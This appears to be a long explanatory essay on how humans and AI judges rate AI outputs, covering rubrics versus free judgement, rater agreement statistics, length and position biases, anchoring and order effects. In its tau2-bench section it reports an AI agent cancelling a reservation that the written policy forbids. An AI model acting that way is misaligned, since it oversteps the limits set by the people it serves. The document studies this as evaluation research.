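|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% | 100% |
| One rater picks the better answer | 80% | 60% |
| A majority of three raters picks the better answer | 90% | 60% |

A rule that picked the better answer in 95% of pairs would be more accurate than free judgement in every row. Another problem with the bad rule is that everyone who follows it makes the same mistakes, so, as with flattery, extra raters can't correct them.

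Agreement does say something about accuracy when mistakes are independent. If each rater is right with probability p, they agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², and so

p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1))

Agreement of 68% gives p = 80%. If Anthropic's researchers and its raters were equally accurate, their 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 76% of the time. For the people counting sources, the formula gives 100%, which is far too high because they make the same mistakes. So high agreement under a fixed rule shows that raters applied the rule the same way, but not that the rule was good.

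### Measuring discretion in existing data

Buyl and colleagues devised a way to measure how raters use their discretion. They used 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each pair of responses in a dataset, GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, and it could answer that neither did. They showed it each pair in both orders and dropped the few cases where its answer depended on the order.

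Each pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus.** At least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other. The principles settle the matter, so the rater has no discretion.
- **Conflict.** Some principles favour one response and some the other, as in the example of the tired user, so the rater has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference.** No principle favours either response, so the rater can choose for any reason or none.

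Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus. They measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which this happens, excluding pairs where the rater had no preference.

To measure a rater's priorities, Buyl and colleagues count how often the rater sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. They then fit a weight w to each principle so that σ(w₁ − w₂) predicts the chance that the rater sides with the first. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of outputs. To compare two raters, they rank each rater's principles by weight and calculate roughly what share of principle pairs the two rankings put in opposite order. This share is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and about 50% for unrelated ones.

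They applied these measures to two public datasets of human preferences about safety. One was the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic and which has 2,354 test pairs. The other was PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, which has 16,422.

Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, they either agreed or favored neither response, and each principle alone favored neither response in more than half of those pairs. No principle prevailed in every conflict it was part of, but hh-rlhf's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave little weight to being helpful or obedient or to protecting free speech, as one would expect in data about harm.

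The raters also often went against a consensus, in 28.9% of such pairs in hh-rlhf and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. All figures in this table are percentages:

| Who or what chose | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU | Priorities unlike the human raters', hh-rlhf | Priorities unlike the human raters', PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
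| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

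The reward models reproduced human priorities fairly well. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, and the Llama-3 reward model ranked about 30 of them (14.3%) in the opposite order from the human raters. But the language models trained against those reward models ended up with priorities no closer to the raters' than before RLHF. If anything, their priorities were slightly further away, though the changes are within the margin of error.

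This would be a serious failure of training if it held generally, but Buyl and colleagues tested it indirectly, by asking each language model which of two responses was better. RLHF trains a model to write good responses, and the model could learn to do that without getting better at judging responses it didn't write.

Some of the figures for the smaller models are also odd. On hh-rlhf, Llama-3 went against the consensus in about two-thirds of cases, whereas random choices would do so half the time. If the published margins are standard errors, the figure for Llama-3 after RLHF is based on only about 55 pairs, compared with some 1,200 for the human raters, presumably because the model rarely stated a preference. Buyl and colleagues write that both Llama-3 and Mistral disagreed with the consensus more than half the time, but their figures for Mistral on hh-rlhf are 8% and 9%.

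### Error, disagreement and a missing principle

A rater could go against a consensus for several reasons, only some of which are "arbitrary". The rater may have misread a response, or cared about something that none of the 21 principles covers. GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle, since applying even "reject cruelty" takes some judgement. GPT-4o's own score of under 1% mostly shows that its judgements are consistent with each other. The raters had also never seen the 21 principles, so they weren't breaking a rule when they chose differently.

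Careless mistakes alone might explain much of the 28.9%. If hh-rlhf's raters were right 76% of the time, as their agreement with Anthropic's researchers suggests, they would disagree with a correct consensus in about 24% of pairs. That estimate is rough, and pairs on which all the principles agree ought to be easier than average, so mistakes would explain less of the 28.9% and the other explanations would account for more.

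The datasets have one human label for each pair, so Buyl and colleagues couldn't separate error from legitimate disagreement. A developer could separate them by showing some pairs to several raters and having each rater judge them twice, some weeks apart. A rater who reverses their own choice has probably made a mistake at least once, whereas raters who consistently choose differently from each other disagree.

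Buyl and colleagues observe that adding principles to a list leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers. A longer list can therefore shift discretion from uncovered pairs to those where principles conflict, without removing much of it, unless the list also specifies which principle takes priority.

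### Combining the same evidence by formula or by judgement

The best evidence on whether rules improve accuracy comes from psychology, where researchers could often check whether predictions came true. Paul Meehl opened the debate with a book in 1954. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of turning the same facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. The clinical method corresponds fairly closely to holistic judgement, and the mechanical method to a rubric total.

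Only a few studies comparing formulas with clinical judgment existed in 1954. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly favoured formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, though it did substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The two reviews probably share some studies, so the 2006 result is only partly independent confirmation.

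Hiring and university admissions are closer to rating, because someone has to weigh several qualities and arrive at one score. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies that predicted outcomes such as supervisors' ratings, promotion and grades. They included only studies in which a formula and a person used the same data to predict the same outcome. The person could have extra information but the formula could not, except possibly in one comparison where it was unclear what the assessors had seen. Kuncel and colleagues also excluded formulas whose variables researchers had chosen because they fit the sample, and adjusted for fitted weights' tendency to predict less accurately on new cases.

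Predictions of job performance were more than 50% better when the data were combined by a formula rather than by judgement. An improvement of that size would, for example, raise the correlation between prediction and performance from 0.20 to just over 0.30. Even experts who knew the job and the organisation predicted less accurately when they combined the data by judgement. The hiring managers who overruled a test also got worse results.

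### Why the formula usually wins

Kuncel and colleagues explain the result with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It treats a judge as someone looking at an outcome through a set of cues, such as test scores and interview answers. The correlation r between the judge's scores and the outcome splits into two parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the cues. Rₛ is how consistently the judge uses the cues, measured as the correlation between the judge's scores and those of the formula that best imitates the judge. G is how closely this imitation matches the formula that best predicts the outcome. C measures insight, or whether the judge's departures from their usual weights go in the right direction.

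As a toy example, let Rₑ be 0.5, G 0.9 and Rₛ 0.8, and suppose the judge has no special insight, so that C is zero. The judge's scores then correlate with the outcome at 0.36. A formula that applies the judge's own weights the same way every time raises Rₛ to 1 and the correlation to 0.45. The best formula would reach 0.50, so most of the available gain in this example comes from consistency alone.

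Discretion can make up for this if the judge's departures from the formula contain enough insight. Here C would have to be about 0.17 for the judge to do as well as the formula that imitates them. According to Kuncel and colleagues, lens model research typically finds C to be zero or very small, and finds that formulas imitating a judge consistently outperform the judge.

That is strong evidence against letting raters vary the weights from one output to the next. It is less relevant to a rubric that leaves something out. The formulas in these studies usually included the important cues, but the rubric in the case of the missing interval didn't cover the drug warning. A rater who rewarded the warning would be using a cue outside the rubric, and C could be much larger when such cues matter. Raters' criteria also change as they see unexpected outputs, and a job applicant's test scores are unlikely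 to contain such surprises.

Another difference is that a hiring formula can take its weights from data on past employees, while a rubric's author often has to guess them. This probably matters less than it seems, because earlier reviews found that the type of formula made little difference, and some of the formulas added up the scores with equal weights.

The findings also don't mean that developers should do without human judgement. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. This favours arrangements like DeepMind's for Sparrow, in which people answered separate questions and a formula combined the answers. Raters might still need great skill to answer such questions, for example to decide whether a warning is correct.

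### Physicians applying the same rubric

Adding up points consistently helps only if raters can agree on which responses have earned them. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a good test of this because physicians both wrote criteria for it and graded answers with them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's method to grade Google's AI Overviews, reports that physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 HealthBench responses, on 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. Each grade records whether a response met a criterion.

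The usual measure of agreement here is macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is high if each physician passes most of the responses that the other passes. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well just by always giving the more common verdict. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when the two verdicts are about equally common.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, shared 52 cases with the original benchmark's public grading data. On those cases, the HealthBench physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728. Automated graders working in English came close, with agreement of 0.667 to 0.674 with the same physicians.

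For the Japanese version, two physicians took the same answer, which came from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6, and independently marked each criterion as met or not. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items whose wording was identical for both. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

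Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The physicians' kappa was 0.512, so they achieved about half of the possible improvement over the chance agreement rate, which works out at about 50%.

The two physicians' disagreements over single criteria mostly didn't cancel out in the total. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where full marks are 1. With about 12 criteria per case, the average difference would have been only about 0.11 if all criteria had carried equal points and the disagreements had fallen at random. Either a few criteria carried a lot of the points, or one physician was often stricter than the other across the criteria. A developer could check which by comparing each physician's average score over many cases.

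*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, made a larger comparison. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each judged whether an answer met a criterion in the same 82,500 cases. The paper describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform". Some of the disagreement may come from training and not from the wording of the criteria, since 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group were residents and nearly all of those in the second were attending physicians.

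These results show that a fixed rubric leaves much discretion even when experts apply it, because each criterion still needs interpreting. They don't show whether the rubric helped, because physicians didn't also judge the same answers without the rubric. The InstructGPT raters' 72.6% agreement and the Japanese physicians' 75.6% can't serve as baselines for each other, because the first is about which of two outputs is better and the second is about whether one output met one criterion.

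### People labelling compliance with a written policy

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, because the same two people answered several questions about the same material. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. A written policy specifies which changes the agent may make. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent politely does so even though the policy doesn't allow it.

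Im and a colleague from the same company independently labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes. They could see the policy and the full conversation but not the benchmark's answers or any automated verdict. For each episode they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
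|---|---|---|
| Handled the request correctly | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Right decision about changing the database | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Complied with the policy, first round | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Complied with the policy, second round | 74.2% | 0.31 |

The annotators agreed least on the question that depended most directly on a written document. They met after the first round, as they had planned to do if necessary, and narrowed the criterion so that an agent complied if its final result complied, even if it had made and corrected mistakes on the way. Then both labelled all the episodes again for compliance.

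Agreement rose by 11 episodes, but kappa didn't improve. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, and two people who answer "compliant" most of the time will often agree by chance. Based on the kappa values, chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%, which accounts for the whole gain. Im points out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, and another measure, Gwet's AC1, nearly doubled from 0.32 to 0.60. So it is unclear whether the annotators understood each other better or just answered "compliant" more often.

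The narrower criterion also measures something different. If an agent reveals one customer's address to another, apologises, and then handles the request properly, the narrower criterion could count that as compliant as long as the final records are in order. Whether this is more valid depends on what the company wants from its agents, which agreement statistics don't measure.

The annotators also did not fix all their rules in advance. While resolving their remaining disagreements, they added a rule for customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation, and applied it to seven episodes. They recorded the change and their reasons for it.

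### When a written rule makes a judge worse

Im then compared automated judges with the final human labels, weighting the 120 episodes to represent all 2,160. One judge was a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, that read the conversation and gave an overall verdict. It gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes, but matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in only 58.4%. Answering "yes" every time would have matched 56.8%, so the judge's high agreement with itself did not make its verdicts valid.

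A very simple fixed rule did better, matching the human labels 76.6% of the time. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 episodes in which the annotators had confirmed a forbidden change, while the small model passed all 11. But the comparison favors the rule, because the benchmark supplied whether a change was called for, and the language model had to work that out.

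The rule's mistakes were also predictable. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but got its content or timing wrong, which the rule didn't cover.

Im did run one comparison in which only the written rules differed, by giving the same model the same conversations with and without the policy. For GPT-4.1 mini it made little difference. For a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect was large:

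| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Matches human labels on handling the request | 73.7% | 58.0% |
| Forbidden changes it passed, out of 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully correct episodes it failed, out of 55 | 11 | 40 |

When given the policy, the model caught every forbidden change but also gave failing grades to most of the agents that had done nothing wrong. The policy covered how agents should behave but not how much each breach should count against them. A judge that treats any possible breach as a failure will be too strict. A scoring rule with weights or examples of acceptable lapses might have avoided this.

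The sample was small, and the judge was a language model, so human raters might react differently. One of the two annotators also designed the study. Still, access to detailed written rules made verdicts less accurate in this controlled study, which is a reason to test a rule on cases where the correct verdict is known before using it for training.

### An experiment on AI ratings

Psychologists have compared formulas with judgement on the same evidence and checked both against real outcomes. The studies of physicians and of tau2-bench annotators measured agreement under written criteria, but had no group that judged the same outputs freely. At fairly modest cost, an experiment could have one group rate AI outputs under written criteria and another rate the same outputs freely, then check both sets of ratings against real outcomes.

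Experts would write a rubric for, say, medical questions before anyone had seen the answers. The researchers would then randomly assign raters from a single pool to two groups, and both groups would see the same pairs of answers. Raters in the first group would only choose the better answer. Those in the second would score both answers on every criterion before choosing, and would be free to choose the answer with the lower total.

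This gives three verdicts on each pair: the first group's free choice, the second group's rubric total, and the second group's choice after marking. Comparing the second group's totals with its choices would repeat the psychologists' test, because both verdicts would draw on evidence the same person had just recorded. Comparing the two groups' choices would show whether going through the criteria helps people notice things, even if they are free to ignore the points.

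Accuracy would have to be measured against a separate standard. A panel of specialists could check each answer against medical references, with plenty of time and without seeing the rubric or the ratings. If the panel had written the rubric, the result would be biased in the rubric's favour. Some of the answers should come from a model trained after the experts finished the rubric, since a fixed rule is most likely to fail on kinds of answer that its authors had never seen.

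The researchers would need about 1,700 independent judgements in each group to distinguish an accuracy of 76% from one of 80%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the panel were itself right only 90% of the time, a true gap of 4 points would appear as 3.2 points, and each group would need about 3,100 judgements. That is still a small fraction of the tens of thousands of ratings that developers collect for training.

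The comparison would also have to account for time. If marking the criteria takes three times as long as choosing freely, the developer could collect three free choices in the time one rubric total takes. In the toy example at 80% accuracy, a majority of three free raters was right 90% of the time, so the rubric would have to beat 90%. If the free raters shared a bias, the rubric might beat the majority, because their votes would then correct fewer mistakes.

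## How rater bias and the order of judgements distort the training signal

Some rating errors disappear when the developer turns scores into comparisons, and others mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. The most damaging errors correlate with a feature of the output, such as its length, because a reward model can learn to reward that feature.

### Which errors survive training

In a simple model, a rater's score for an output has four parts:

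score = quality + rater's generosity + random error + bias from the output's features

Generosity is the same for everything the rater scores, so it disappears in a comparison.

A rater's strictness still affects training if the developer trains on the scores themselves. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on people's choices between two answers with regression models trained to predict an answer's score. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the best regression model scored 93.0% and the best model trained only on choices scored 92.7%. Strictness evidently did little harm here, probably because several people rated each answer and the researchers averaged the most similar ratings. It would do more harm if one strict rater scored most of a particular model's outputs, because a regression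 model would then learn to mark down that model's style.

Strictness also matters when raters apply yes-or-no criteria. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, four people checked the same 151 items for straw men, or misrepresentations of an opposing view, and found 42, 7, 40 and 12. If a rubric deducted a point for each straw man, the totals would depend heavily on who applied it. The two people who found 42 and 40 were about equally strict, but they often flagged different items. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16.

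Random error weakens the signal without reversing it. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1 on the reward scale, so careful raters prefer A 73% of the time. If raters record the wrong choice in 20% of comparisons, A's share falls to 64% and the estimated reward gap falls to 0.57. Collecting more ratings won't bring the gap back to 1, but A stays ahead. The developer needs about 2.8 times as many ratings to be as sure that A is better as they would be without the errors. Smaller gaps also act much like a larger β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the developer can partly compensate by lowering β.

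As with flattery, collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias toward a feature such as length. In another toy example, the longer of two answers is worse by 0.5, but raters' preference for length adds 0.8 to its perceived quality. The bias raises how often raters choose the longer answer from 38% (σ(−0.5)) to 57% (σ(0.3)). A majority vote of 101 such raters would pick the longer, worse answer about 93% of the time.

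### Biases in how people judge AI text

Length bias is hard to measure in ordinary ratings because longer answers often contain more useful information. A cleaner test would give raters two versions of the same answer, one padded with sentences that add nothing. The raters in the toy example would choose the padded version 69% of the time, from which the developer could calculate the bonus of 0.8. The developer could then subtract the bonus from other comparisons and find that the longer answer was worse by 0.5. If the developer instead estimated the bonus from ordinary pairs, it might also remove credit that long answers had earned.

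*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of tone by having people judge outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements when they marked errors. This matters for rubrics because marking errors already means applying a specific criterion. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive, though developers have long since replaced the models it studied.

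Raters may also favour an answer because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Slight preferences accounted for 3.7 points of this roughly 5-point gap, so if position was the cause, it mattered mostly in close calls. But Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Reversing the order for half the raters would have separated the two explanations.

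Even if position caused the whole difference, coming second would add only about 0.13 on the reward scale. Reward models usually score one output at a time without receiving its position, so if the order is random, a preference for the second response only adds noise. The preference becomes harmful when one model's outputs usually come second, because the reward model then learns to favour that model's style.

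Showing raters a suggested answer can have a much larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccines. Some worked alone. Others saw labels from GPT-4 as a list of suggestions, as a list that named AI as its source, or already highlighted on the screen.

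| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's labels | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The accuracy figure of 0.79 comes from the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were identical throughout, so it appeared more accurate only because people had moved towards its answers. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident, and they did no worse on questions testing their understanding of the task. Suggestions didn't save time, though part of the increase in time taken may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

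A majority of people marked the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts when they worked without GPT-4's list, and in 19 when they saw it. The experiment had no expert labels to show which number was closer to the truth, and some of the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. The task also differed from rating AI outputs, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists may be harder to sway. Still, a developer who shows raters an AI judge's verdict risks training a reward model on the AI's judgements while believing they are the raters' own. High agreement between the raters would not rule this out, because they all saw the same suggestion.

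AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, randomly chosen from below the pass mark of 4. Scores fell clearly in seven of the eight models, including by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, neither of which is current. Calling the text a revision may explain part of the drop, but a warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce it in the one case the researchers tested.

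### Contrast, assimilation and the gambler's fallacy

A rater's earlier judgements can distort later ones. In a contrast effect, an excellent output makes the next one look worse. In assimilation, the rater stays close to the previous score, so an output benefits from following a good one. Raters can also fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical results is due to end. A rater who has just approved four answers may expect the fifth to fail, even if the answers are in random order.

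*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015) illustrates this belief with two sequences of 21 coin tosses. The first is typical of what people imagine and never has more than two heads or tails in a row. The second comes from real tosses and contains a run of five heads and a run of five tails.

*Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examines judges deciding asylum claims, loan officers reviewing applications, and baseball umpires calling pitches. In all three settings, decision-makers were less likely to make the same decision twice in a row, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The pattern was stronger after longer runs of the same decision, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when decision-makers were less experienced or had weaker incentives to be accurate. Chen and colleagues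 consider the gambler's fallacy the best explanation but can't completely rule out contrast effects.

Rating AI outputs often meets these conditions, since raters may judge dozens of similar answers in quick succession. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found order effects in this kind of work. They tested whether a crowdworker's label depended on the worker's previous label after accounting for the correct answer:

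Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂·Gold + η

Here Yₜ is the current label, Yₜ₋₁ is the previous label, Gold is the expert's answer, and η is random error. For yes-or-no labels, they used the logistic version of this equation. β₁ is zero if order has no effect. A negative β₁ suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and a positive one suggests assimilation.

In one task, workers read about two events and said which happened first. Excluding workers who gave every item the same label, β₁ was −0.51. This estimate implies that a worker who would answer "the first event" half the time after giving the opposite answer would do so only about 38% of the time after answering "the first event". The gambler's fallacy seems a more likely cause than contrast, because neither answer is better than the other. The effect was weaker (β₁ = −0.19) in a second task, where workers judged whether one sentence followed from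 another.

When workers scored translations on a 100-point slider, the effect went the other way. Sentences scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring sentence than after a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order. Some of this gap could be chance, since the fixed order yielded only about 1,200 neighbouring pairs of sentences. But β₁ was also positive, at 0.03 for good workers. That figure may be too low, because the measure of true quality was an average of scores given in the same order and would have absorbed some of the effect.

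Newer evidence on contrast effects is mostly anecdotal. The *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that after several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might otherwise have received.

An order effect can change the measured gap between two models. In a toy example, model A's outputs have a quality of 0 and model B's have a quality of 0.5. Under contrast, each rating falls by 0.2 times the previous output's quality. If the outputs alternate, A always follows B and scores −0.1, while B always follows A and scores 0.5, so the measured gap is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Under assimilation of the same strength, each rating rises by 0.2 times the previous output's quality.

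| Order of outputs | Measured gap under contrast | Measured gap under assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B alternate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One of each per prompt, in random order | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Fully random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row is closest to the usual way of collecting human feedback, where raters see several answers to one prompt together. Each answer is then more likely than not to follow its rival, so some distortion remains even if the order within each prompt is random. In this example B still wins in every row, but a developer would misjudge how much better it is.

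### Caution at the start, and changes over a session

Raters who have seen only one or two outputs don't know how good or bad the rest will be, so they may avoid extreme scores. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) tested this with five items and 240 workers, giving each of the 120 possible orders to two workers. The two worst items scored lower when they came later, and the best item scored somewhat higher when it came later, so scores were closer together at the start of the sequence.

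Order doesn't always affect judgements, or at least not strongly enough to notice. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) found no significant link between a project's position in the grading order and its chance of receiving either of two high grades. But each student graded only 8 to 12 projects, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Ratings also change over longer sessions. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed judgements by 908 people, who each labelled a batch of up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom but couldn't establish the cause. Everyone who labelled a given batch saw the tweets in the same order,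 and the researchers acknowledge that a fault in the randomisation could also explain the decline.

Besides fatigue, standards can drift because a rater's idea of a category widens or narrows with exposure. One annotator for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* suspected this while labelling which uses of a rhetorical device were annoying. Annoying uses were rare, and people looking for something rare may gradually start to count milder cases. That would produce more positive labels over time, the opposite of what happened with the tweets, so a developer can't assume that standards always drift in one direction.

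The largest study here is of university grading. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) based their main analysis on about 10 million records from Canvas, a system through which students submit work and receive grades. After allowing for differences between graders and for students' past results, they found that the 50th to 60th pieces of work a grader marked scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite.

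Canvas sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the order, so students with surnames near the end of the alphabet tend to be marked late in course after course. When some graders worked from Z to A, students with early surnames got lower grades instead, which is good evidence that the order caused the difference. The size of the effect is less clear. The paper's text gives a loss of 0.15 standard deviations for surnames from U to Z, but its chart shows roughly a tenth of that. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between the ends of the alphabet.

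Graders may have given lower scores later in the sequence because they had become better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue against this because students complained more often about late grades, even after allowing for the score. But they ordered the work by when each grade was last changed, so a grade revised after a complaint would count as late. This could account for some of the extra complaints. The evidence that later work received lower grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that those grades were less accurate.

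A developer could easily repeat Canvas's mistake by having raters always score the old model's outputs before the new model's. Raters who grew tired or stricter would then give the new model lower scores. An effect as large as the one in Canvas would hide a real improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. Randomising the order would spread the effect across both models, adding noise without favouring either.

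### What each remedy fixes

Randomising the order is the easiest protection, and Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for every rater. Suppose contrast adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each rating. If 15 people see the same order, their average keeps the full error of 0.2, while 15 separate orders reduce it to about 0.05. Developers often collect only one rating per output, so they can't average out the error in a single output's rating. But a reward model learns from many similar outputs, and with separate orders their errors will tend to cancel.

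Randomising the order of related outputs removes context that raters may need. In a study of emotion labels, *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), workers agreed more when they heard or read utterances in random order than in the context of the surrounding speech. Higher agreement doesn't make the random-order labels more valid, because context can change what an utterance means. A rater judging a chatbot's fifth reply needs to see the first four, so a developer should shuffle the order of conversations but keep each one intact.

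Another remedy is to judge one criterion at a time, marking all the outputs for accuracy before marking any for clarity. This stops a good mark for accuracy from raising the mark for clarity. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) provides the best data on this problem, though its rater was a language model. When GPT-4 scored the coherence and factual consistency of summaries in a single response, the two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores matched experts' scores less well when it gave them third or fourth instead of first.

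People may need separate passes less than GPT-4 did, since their scores were already much less tightly linked. Separate passes also change what raters report. In Beck and colleagues' data, people at the start of a batch labelled about 28% of tweets as hate speech when both questions appeared on one screen, and 34–35% when they answered one question for the whole batch before starting the other. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. According to Beck and colleagues, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that such design choices affected models trained on the labels.

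A separate pass also requires raters to make many similar decisions in quick succession, the conditions in which Chen and colleagues found the strongest reversals. Mathur and colleagues saw no clear order effect among good workers who rated headlines for several emotions in turn, perhaps because six other judgements came between one rating for anger and the next. Separate passes may therefore reduce the influence of one criterion on another while increasing the influence of one output on the next. A developer could compromise by dividing the outputs into short blocks and changing the criterion after each block.

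Anchor examples, which are outputs with agreed scores, help raters learn the scale before they start. They should reduce early caution, because a rater who has seen a 1 and a 10 has less reason to avoid the ends of the scale early on. Repeating them during the work could also slow drift. In the translation study, β₁ for good workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.015 in the last, which suggests that people settle into a scale with practice. Unlike GPT-4's suggestions, an anchor example gives a score for a different output and leaves the current one open. It can still pull ratings towards its own score, so the set should cover the whole scale. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention earlier research in which seeing previous scores helped human raters calibrate when their individual ratings were noisy.

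Having raters score the same items again can reveal drift but doesn't correct it. For *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about social influence on teenagers, annotators labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. If the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, a rater's average change over 30 texts has a standard error of 0.26 points. The test would reliably detect one rater's drift only if it were well over half a point, though pooling many raters would reveal a smaller drift that they shared. Raters may also remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

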